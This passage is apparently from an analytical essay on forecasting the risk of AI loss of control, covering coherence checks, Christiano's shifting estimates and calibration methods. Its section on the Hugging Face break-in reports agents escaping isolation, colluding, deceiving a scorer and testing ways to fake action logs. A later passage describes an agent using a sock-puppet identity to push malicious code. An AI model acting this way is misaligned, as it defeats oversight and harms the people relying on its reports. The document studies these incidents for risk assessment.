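Researchers can ask a model the same question in hundreds of ways and look for contradictions, which is a clear advantage over human panels. Suppose a model puts the chance of permanent loss of control by the end of 2030 at 0.5%. Asked separately, it puts the chance of rapid progress at 25%, and the risk of permanent loss of control at 1% if progress is rapid and 0.1% otherwise. Those answers imply a risk of 0.325%, which contradicts the 0.5% it gave directly.

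If the model had to bet at the prices its forecasts imply, a bettor could take its money without knowing anything about AI. The bettor would sell the model a $5 ticket that pays $1,000 if humans lose control, then buy two tickets from it with the same payout, one for loss of control with rapid progress ($2.50) and one for loss of control without it ($0.75). The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bettor keeps $1.75. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

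Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, collected models' forecasts of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against those forecasts. The method doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it suits forecasts that nobody can score. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in a question could make the incoherence about ten times worse.

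*Latent Coherence* (2026) extends this to the law of total probability, the rule that the $5 ticket breaks. It tested seven leading models and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Longer reasoning made no difference, and persistent contradictions in a model's answers to a question were a sign that those answers were wrong. The institute could therefore use checks like these to decide which of AIRO's forecasts to distrust.

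These checks can't show that a forecast is right, because a model that gave every route to loss of control a probability of zero would pass them all. Researchers could also repeat the experiment that asked college graduates for percentages and then for "1 in X", this time with models. If the models' answers changed by a factor of hundreds of thousands, as the graduates' did, the 0.47% would mean very little.

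### Skills that still need testing

After talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander listed open questions about AI forecasters. The first concerns conditional forecasts, the kind that produced AIRO's factor of 1.42. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind top superforecasters.

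Causal forecasts are harder still. A high score on the capabilities index in March 2027 might accompany a higher risk because capable AI is dangerous, or because both result from a race between companies. Only in the first case would holding the score down, and changing nothing else, make people safer. We see only one real history, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times, which shows them the true probabilities and the effect of the change.

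Simulations can also test forecasts of rare events, which the institute had planned to do after the 2022 tournament. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) notes that good calibration on ordinary questions does not carry over well to rare ones, so it scores rare events separately. The models it tested set their upper limits too low when forecasting further ahead, which gave extreme outcomes too little probability. If forecasts about the real world have the same flaw, AIRO's figures for 2050 and 2100 deserve less trust than those for the next year or two.

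Alexander's third item is AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. Some experts doubt that the forecasters' methods are flawed. If one surprise, such as faster AI research, caused most of the misses, they are weaker evidence of a flaw than so many misses would otherwise be.

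If AIRO's models make the same mistake, their risk forecasts are probably too low as well, though not necessarily by much. Suppose scores in the top quarter of their forecast for March 2027 really have a 50% chance, twice what the models' answers imply. With the same factor of 1.42, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would rise from 0.47% to at least 0.54%. The correction could be much larger if the models have also underestimated how much the risk depends on progress.

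## Paul Christiano's estimates from 2023 to 2026

A group's median estimate can change because its members changed their minds or because new members joined. Following one person's estimates avoids this ambiguity. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, has published estimates of the risk of an AI takeover since 2023. At OpenAI, he helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

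Christiano's estimates are 22%, 4%, 15%, about 10% and "something like a coin flip". They differ mostly because he was answering different questions.

### What each number refers to

In April 2023 Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. He assigned 15% to a takeover by AI systems that people build and 7% to a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds. He expected almost all of the risk to come within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He took people's efforts to prevent a takeover into account in these figures.

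Christiano (2026) gave his next estimates on 9 September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. In a footnote, he put his all-things-considered probability at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening, where he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible.

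A week later, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead.

The table adds two other researchers' estimates, discussed below.

| Forecast | Event | Window | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023: 22% | AI takeover | None | None |
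| Christiano, September 2026: 4% and 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year and three years | None |
| Christiano, lecture, November 2026: about 50% | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible |
| Christiano, podcast, November 2026: about 10% | AI takeover or disempowerment | One year | None |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026: over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
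| Nikola Jurkovic, November 2026: about 50% | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | End of 2030 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Only the 4% and the 10% are close enough to treat as answers to the same question. The coin flip, or 50%, covers the same length of time as the 15%, but it assumes AI development continues at full speed, so it doesn't show that his forecast more than tripled in two months. If he had held both views at once, he could have given full speed at most a 30% chance, because a 30% chance of a 50% risk would account for the whole 15%. Wells also reports him saying that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments slowed development. His overall three-year estimate had therefore probably risen above 15% by November, though he did not give a new one.

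The 22% has no deadline, so comparing it with his 2026 estimate doesn't show whether he has become more worried. His 15% for a takeover within three years means that his total probability of a takeover in September 2026 was at least 15%. That total could still have been 22%, with most of the danger now expected by 2029. In 2023 he also gave a 50% chance of a takeover by AI systems that people build if nobody tried to prevent one, and 15% otherwise. The same two numbers appear in his 2026 estimates, but the 2023 ones had no deadline.

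Summaries often omit these details. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the coin flip as a 50% chance that things end disastrously if we press ahead as fast as we can. This description includes the condition but omits the three years.

### From three years to 2030 and 2040

The September figures imply that the yearly risk rises. If h is the hazard in each of the second and third years, then

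0.96 × (1 − h)² = 0.85

which gives h of about 5.9%. Christiano apparently thought each of those years about one and a half times as dangerous as the first. This fits his view that the full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years.

Christiano's estimates cover the three years to September 2029. If the hazard stayed at 5.9% a year after that, the probability of permanent loss of control would be about 22% by the end of 2030 and 57% by the end of 2040. If it halved every year instead, because people had learned to control the new systems, the probabilities would be about 18% and 20%. His estimates therefore largely determine a forecast for 2030, but a forecast for 2040 depends mostly on how the hazard changes after September 2029.

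### Why 4% became 10%

Going from 4% to 10% changes the odds from 1:24 to 1:9, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But part of the change may not be a response to evidence. The November window is two months later than the September one. His September figures put more risk in the second year, so moving the window raises 4% to about 4.4% and reduces the ratio to about 2.4. The November event is also slightly broader, since it includes reversible takeovers.

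"More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is also very rough. Measured in odds, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so Christiano could have said the same thing in November without having changed his mind.

He does give reasons for being more worried. In the September statement, he argued that the six months after AI research is fully automated could bring more progress in algorithms than the past nine years or so, and he believed this would produce superintelligence. Companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility". He expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment became more robust.

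By November, Christiano had new evidence about the speed of AI progress. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and to METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. He also told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

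News of faster AI progress could explain the whole increase, without any change in how hard AI is to control. Suppose that only superintelligence could take over, and that if it arrived within a year, it would have a 30% chance of taking over in that year. A 4% risk then implies a 13% chance of superintelligence within a year, and a 10% risk implies a 33% chance. This is only an illustration, since he published no one-year figure for superintelligence in September, and the one-in-three chance assumes no slowdown.

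### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which alarmed many people more than any other incident that year. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano discussed the break-in in his opening lecture. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research.

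OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to get the answer to any task in the test. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found the answer, so they tried to deceive it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, agents ran small tests of a method for faking the record of an agent's actions.

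The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they looked almost entirely at one week. Their remit did not include a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week.

To use this as evidence about permanent loss of control by the end of 2030, a forecaster has to estimate its likelihood ratio. In the lecture, Christiano said that we had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". This covers only how likely we would be to see these things if something really bad were coming. If we would also expect to see them when nothing very bad is coming, they are only weak evidence.

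The numbers in this table are invented to show three ways of reading the incident.

| Reading | Chance of incident if loss of control is coming | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A 5% forecast becomes | A 0.5% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents have shown they will do what a takeover requires | 45% | 15% | 3 | 13.6% | 1.5% |
| Persistent agents with impossible tasks would do this in any case | 40% | 40% | 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
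| An early warning makes people act in time | 30% | 45% | 0.67 | 3.4% | 0.33% |

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) argues for raising the forecast. She had helped investigate the incident and had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately to look for answer keys. She was surprised by the scale of the incident and that the agents coordinated, helped one another and tampered with records. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she wrote, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was judging how far the agents' behaviour had come, not giving a 50% probability that a takeover will happen. She adds that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company (quoted in Newton, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*).

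The agents' behavior also has a fairly ordinary explanation. Cotra says in Patel's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) that roughly 30% to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and that the agents had learned in training to keep trying even when a task looked impossible. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides the important issues. He is right that calling the agents rogue doesn't explain what they did. But the ordinary explanation isn't very reassuring, because it closely matches Christiano's theory that training for reward leads agents to undermine control. Such an incident should leave the forecast unchanged only if it is equally likely whether or not people go on to fix this training problem.

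People found out and responded, which is evidence for lowering the forecast. Newton reports that OpenAI announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. In a summary published a day after the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", as opposed to the scorer. If AI systems usually misbehave clumsily and visibly before they can do so successfully, developers get a chance to correct them. However, Newton notes that a few agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

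On balance, the incident seems to justify a modest increase, with a ratio of perhaps 1.5 to 2, which would raise a 5% forecast to between 7% and 10%. It removed much of the doubt about whether large numbers of agents would cooperate against their developer's wishes, but it did not show that they wanted power for its own sake or could have kept it. The size of the increase also depends on how likely each person had thought such an incident was. By the averaging rule, someone who had given it a 50% chance in 2026 can at most double their forecast.

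Moody counts three major incidents of this kind. The other two are a case where OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and one during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano used the test incident as an example in his lecture. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code, then created a second identity to persuade a human maintainer that the code was acceptable. The three incidents probably share a cause in the way companies train agents, so they provide less evidence than three independent incidents would, and a forecaster can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

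The Hugging Face and AI Security Institute incidents were both public by 9 September, when Christiano gave his 4% estimate. They therefore can't explain the rise to 10% unless he later came to see them differently.

### A test for revising too much or too little

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a way to check whether people overreact to news, even before anyone knows the outcome. It compares a forecast's movement, which is the sum of its squared changes, with the uncertainty removed, which is the first forecast's uncertainty minus the last one's. The uncertainty in a forecast p is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If someone updates correctly, movement and uncertainty removed are equal on average, because expected updates cancel out. Over many forecasts, more movement than uncertainty removed is a sign that people revise too much, and less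 movement is a sign that they revise too little.

Movement equals the uncertainty removed only on average. If a perfect forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and then learns the outcome all at once, the uncertainty removed is always 0.09. The movement is 0.1², or 0.01, in the 90% of cases where the event doesn't happen, and 0.9², or 0.81, in the 10% where it does. Weighted by those probabilities, the movement averages 0.09. But in any single case it is either a ninth of the uncertainty removed or nine times as much, so even a perfect forecaster appears to have updated too little or too much.

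Christiano's move from 4% to 10% looks like an overreaction, but it could have been a correct update. The movement was 0.0036, and his uncertainty rose from 0.038 to 0.09 instead of falling. Suppose that in September he had a one-in-three chance of seeing news that would take him to 10% and a two-in-three chance of seeing news that would take him to 1%. Those average to exactly 4%, so he would be updating correctly, and he would still appear to overreact a third of the time.

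Including the 22% makes the calculation worse, because the 22% and the 4% cover different periods. The series 22%, 4%, 10% has a movement of 0.036 and removes 0.082 of uncertainty, which makes Christiano look slow to revise his estimates. Most of that movement comes from the fall of 18 percentage points between the first two figures, which was not a revision of his forecast.

A fair test would need many forecasts, preferably from many people, of one event with a fixed deadline, such as permanent loss of control by the end of 2030. Forecasts for "the next year" don't qualify, since the period changes each time. The test also counts noise as movement. In 2023 Christiano said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything. Such swings would fail the test only because he had not settled on a number.

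### Hubinger and Jurkovic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". His estimate covers a longer period than any of Christiano's from 2026, and a narrower event. In 2023 Christiano thought that about half of takeovers would kill most people. At that rate, his 15% over three years includes about a 7.5% chance of a takeover that kills most people by September 2029. If the risk stayed constant over time, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only a 3.1% chance over three. Christiano therefore appears more worried about the next few years, unless Hubinger's estimate is well above 10%.

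Jurkovic's coin toss is much closer to Christiano's 50%. Both assume that nobody substantially slows AI down, though "as fast as possible" is the stronger assumption. Jurkovic's deadline is the end of 2030, about fourteen months later. If Christiano's 50% reflected a constant hazard rate that continued for those extra months, it would rise to about 62%. Jurkovic also includes more ways for things to go wrong. Faisal lists his three most dangerous scenarios as an AI system out of control, people using AI to build biological weapons, and leaders handing too much decision-making to machines. Christiano's number covers only takeover, so he is the more pessimistic on this comparison.

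The public often hears this argument as a claim that humanity will be extinct by 2030, which has little to do with these forecasts. A former OpenAI and Anthropic employee told a television interviewer that the human species might not be here in five years, and Marcus (2026) rejects that prediction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Even if Marcus is right about extinction, Christiano could be right about a takeover that most people survive.

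### "A hunch with a percent sign"

Hubinger's post provoked two objections to giving a personal probability of doom, or p(doom). In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that nobody has measured anything, there is no agreed method, and there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a base rate. In her view, averaging many such numbers just produces another baseless number, and the public accepts them because of the speaker's reputation. She also thinks these numbers distract people from the harm AI already does, and notes that a public database lists more than 1,600 incidents.

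Shendruk is right that p(doom) is not a statistic, and anyone who hears "10%" as though it were a rate of plane crashes has been misled. But people have to make decisions about events with no track record, and refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement. A government that does nothing about AI takeover is acting as if the risk were small or beyond its power to reduce. Giving a number lets others see how large someone thinks the risk is and ask why. The number also needs an accurate time frame. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030". At a constant hazard, 10% in a decade would be only about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so her restatement more than doubles the risk that Hubinger's estimate implies by that date.

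Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is more sympathetic to forecasting and mainly doubts that these numbers are useful. He argues that the usual way to hold forecasters accountable, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, doesn't work if the event is everyone's death. He also thinks many predictions are small talk or a bid for attention. Even an accurate forecast can leave out an important question. A maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops.

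Harford's mainframe example is a good argument against giving a number without an explanation. A regulator can't tell what to do from Christiano's 15%, but his account of automated research, badly aimed training and weak security suggests several things to work on. In the interview, for instance, he argued that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can keep them from being stolen. The mainframe example is a weaker argument against giving both a number and an explanation, because the number helps a regulator decide how much effort the problem deserves.

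In the September footnote, Christiano says that his figures are a way of stating his subjective beliefs and communicating "roughly how big I think the problem is", and that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates. In 2023 he asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. If that means they are accurate to within a factor of about three, they are precise enough to distinguish his view from the expert panel's 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but not to distinguish his 4% from his 10%.

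## Checking calibration when the event has not happened

Christiano gave a 15% chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control by September 2029. If people are still in control then, that won't show he was wrong, because he gave that outcome an 85% chance. Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the forecast probabilities imply, so checking calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

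Where such sets exist, forecasts are often well calibrated. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved prediction-market contracts and found that events priced at a given probability happened about that often, over periods from hours to years. But closer analysis found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

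In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues explain why this success doesn't show that forecasts of AGI are reliable. AGI has not arrived, so no forecast of its date has been shown to be right. Someone who is well calibrated about next year's test scores may be badly calibrated about a vaguely defined event much further away. There is also no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of AI relative to superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting. These problems apply at least as strongly to permanent loss of control, which is harder to recognise than AGI.

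Old predictions don't help much either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines that could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts' or from earlier predictions that had failed. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and asks whether a machine that plays chess well would count.

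### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament asked precise questions, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The clearest surprises in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* are about AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
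| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less surprised. The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which overstates how much more they deserve to be trusted about the speed of AI progress. A ratio of between 2 and 4 is fairer.

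The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In these examples, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

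The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. For permanent loss of control, the no-change rule would give a probability of zero every year and score perfectly as long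 as the event did not happen. A good score on questions like these is therefore weak evidence that someone can foresee a break with the past.

### Accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk

The institute also sorted participants by their accuracy on short-range questions and compared their forecasts of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the worried nor the sceptical participants can cite a better short-range record as a reason to trust their forecasts.

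This weakens an earlier argument for the lower forecasts, that the participants who best predicted one another's answers gave lower risks. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy preferred the superforecasters' estimates partly for that reason and partly because of what Clancy called scant evidence about how their track records compare with experts'. The 2025 results add to that evidence and show the two groups tied.

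Forecasting skill could still matter for long-range questions despite the near-zero correlation, because scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores came from skill, and the true correlation between skill and a low forecast of AI risk was 0.3. The measured correlation would then be about 0.15. Even with all 169 participants, chance alone would produce a correlation between -0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of samples, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

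The scores also combine AI with climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. Accuracy about AI in particular might correlate with a certain view of AI risk, but the few AI questions that have resolved are too closely related to test this well. Someone who correctly predicted the speed of AI progress might still be wrong about whether people can control the resulting systems. The experts' better record on AI is therefore a much stronger reason to move toward their probability of rapid progress than to adopt their probability of catastrophe if progress is rapid.

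More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The institute's newer panel answers many more questions about AI and may produce useful results sooner. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says it wants to find out what the panel's most accurate members believe about other topics.

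### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

In October 2026 Todd, a member of that panel, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Most of the forecasts were too low, often by a wide margin.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
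| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Autumn 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench were higher than most. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate the pace of progress, and only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, well above the $38 billion the scenario gave the largest AI company. This evidence favours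 the scenario's timeline, but its ending has not been tested.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many of Todd's early forecasts fell between the new trend and the old one. Todd had also wrongly measured progress on tests in percentage points. When AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

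Other forecasters did better over a shorter period, predicting the pace of AI progress fairly well, but their clearest misses were still underestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for 2025, and AI reached 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

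Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were right that it would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Permanent loss of control depends on both AI's abilities and its effects on the world. Todd's scoring supports giving more weight to rapid progress by 2030, but it doesn't show that every consequence of that progress will also come early.

### Three quiet years

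Suppose one forecaster gives a 15% chance of permanent loss of control within three years, another gives 0.2%, and a reader trusts them equally. Three years later humans are still in control. The first forecaster had given that outcome 85% and the second 99.8%, so the likelihood ratio is 99.8/85, or about 1.17. The reader should now trust the second forecaster slightly more, by about 54 to 46.

The reader's own forecast hardly changes. It started at 7.6%, the average of 15% and 0.2%. If both forecasters give the same numbers again for the next three years, the new weighted average is 7.0%. At this rate, the reader would need about 55 quiet years to favour the second forecaster by 95 to 5.

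If humans did lose control, the ratio would be 75 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster, but by then it would be too late for the reader to use the answer.

Years without a loss of control are even weaker evidence about a forecast's calibration if the warnings changed what happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can affect the events they describe, for example by attracting funding or prompting regulation. A government might read the 15% forecast, impose strong controls and prevent a takeover that would otherwise have happened. The forecaster should have allowed for some chance of this, but might reasonably have expected a weaker response. A conditional forecast can't be scored at all if its condition isn't met. For example, Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds over three years assumes that AI development continues as fast as possible, which would no longer be true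 if companies slowed down.

### How many questions it takes

A larger set of events can show whether a forecaster's small probabilities are about right. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of many unrelated events, and a critic thinks 5% would be more accurate. Once the outcomes of 181 such events are known, one rule is to side with the critic if five or more happened and with the forecaster otherwise. If one of them is right, this rule picks the other at most 5% of the time. With 85 events and a cutoff of three, the rule would pick the critic about 5% of the time when the forecaster is right, and the forecaster about 20% of the time when the critic is right.

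The table applies the 5% limit to other pairs of forecasts. The third row uses the tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

| Two forecasts | Independent questions needed | Events that favour the higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% or 15% | 19 | 1 or more |
| 1% or 5% | 181 | 5 or more |
| 0.01% or 0.35% | 1,355 | 2 or more |
| 0.1% or 1% | 630 | 3 or more |

Nineteen questions would be enough to tell apart the two forecasters in the previous example, but each question would have to be something like a separate history of the world in which AI may or may not take over, and we can observe only one history. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that this problem applies to forecasting in general, because a probability describes a range of possible outcomes and we see only one of them.

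The questions also have to be independent. If each pair has a correlation of 0.05, 181 questions provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that number above 20. Questions about AI are probably more strongly correlated, since one unexpected advance can change the answers to many at once.

Even with ordinary probabilities, tournaments are often too short to identify the better forecaster. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, and rivals who made random errors. In tournaments of 50 questions, a rival whose forecasts were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time. With 100 questions, a standard statistical test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

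### When nobody is left to keep the record

Forecasts of extinction also face an observer selection effect. Anyone who checks whether humanity survived will find that it did, however dangerous the period was. If a forecaster gave 15% to extinction rather than to loss of control, three years of survival may therefore be weaker evidence than the ratio of 1.17 implies.

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence survival provides about the risk of extinction. Imagine a thousand dangerous worlds with a 15% risk of extinction over three years and a thousand safe ones with a 0.2% risk. At the end, about 850 of the dangerous worlds and 998 of the safe ones still have people in them. Someone who reasons as a randomly chosen survivor among all these worlds should put the chance of living in a safe one at 54%, the same figure as before. On another view, survival is not evidence and the odds stay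 at 50 to 50, because both kinds of world were certain to contain someone who would look back and see survival.

The dispute matters little over three years, because surviving that long is weak evidence even on the first view. It matters more for long records. Fifty-five years of survival would favour the safer hypothesis by 95 to 5 on the first view, but would leave the odds at 50 to 50 on the second.

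Loss of control is less affected, because many people could survive it and notice. Suppose a third of losses of control leave no survivors. The 15% then consists of a 10% chance of a loss with survivors and a 5% chance of one without. Even on the view that survival proves nothing, people still being in control favours the lower forecast by about 53 to 47. If every loss of control left survivors, the full 54 to 46 would apply on either view.

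People who live through a gradual loss of control may not recognise it, so the years recorded as free of it could include some in which control had already been lost. Extinction doesn't raise this problem. A forecaster of loss of control therefore has to worry more that observers will be mistaken than that none will survive.

### Consistent answers

Researchers can't wait for the outcome, so they look for other signs that a forecast is reliable. The easiest to check is coherence, meaning that a person's answers are consistent across dates and question wordings.

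Grace and colleagues treat the large effects of question wording in their survey as evidence against the accuracy of AI researchers' forecasts. They also argue that if respondents give very different answers to the same question, most of them can't be close to the truth. We can't tell from either observation which answers are accurate.

Language models' persistent contradictions tend to go with wrong answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong, for models and people alike.

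Scores on near-term questions are more informative because they compare forecasts with actual events. They can distinguish the tournament's participants from the public, and ForecastBench uses them to rank AI systems. In the tournament, though, they did not predict participants' beliefs about the long-term risks, let alone who was right about them.

### Rare events in other fields

Forecasts of rare events outside AI could at least show whether someone uses very small probabilities sensibly. Clancy mentions a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Like a forecast of AI catastrophe, this one covers a decade and concerns rare, harmful events that people would cause deliberately. Unlike a forecast for 2030, it covers a period that has ended, but such attacks are so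 uncommon that one decade produces few outcomes to learn from.

Studies comparing experts with skilled generalists are also surprisingly scarce, according to the review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In others, the experts had aims besides accuracy, or there were too few of them to combine into a good group forecast. Clancy cites a study of development programmes in which superforecasters were better than academics at giving ranges for the programmes' effects several years ahead. This is useful evidence about ranges, but programmes to reduce poverty have little in common with AI takeovers.

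AI could supply many more questions. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions from news articles and company research, and other agents to determine the answers a few months later. The answer was yes for about 29% of them. They estimate that about 4% of the questions were unusable, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that their system determined the answer correctly about 95% of the time.

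That accuracy is fine for ordinary questions but too low for rare events. When a human checked 100 of the answers, one yes should have been a no. If about 1% of events that did not happen are recorded as having happened, then events with a true probability of 0.1% will appear to happen about 1.1% of the time. A forecaster who correctly gave them a 0.1% chance would seem to have given forecasts about ten times too low. A test of very small probabilities therefore needs a human to check every yes, which is feasible because there should be few of them.

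As with tests in simulated worlds, a good result would show skill with small probabilities, not knowledge of AI.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by their answers to test questions. Researchers use it in subjects where data are poor, including food safety and ice sheet melting. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of test questions whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. According to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, the test questions should be closely related to the questions of interest.

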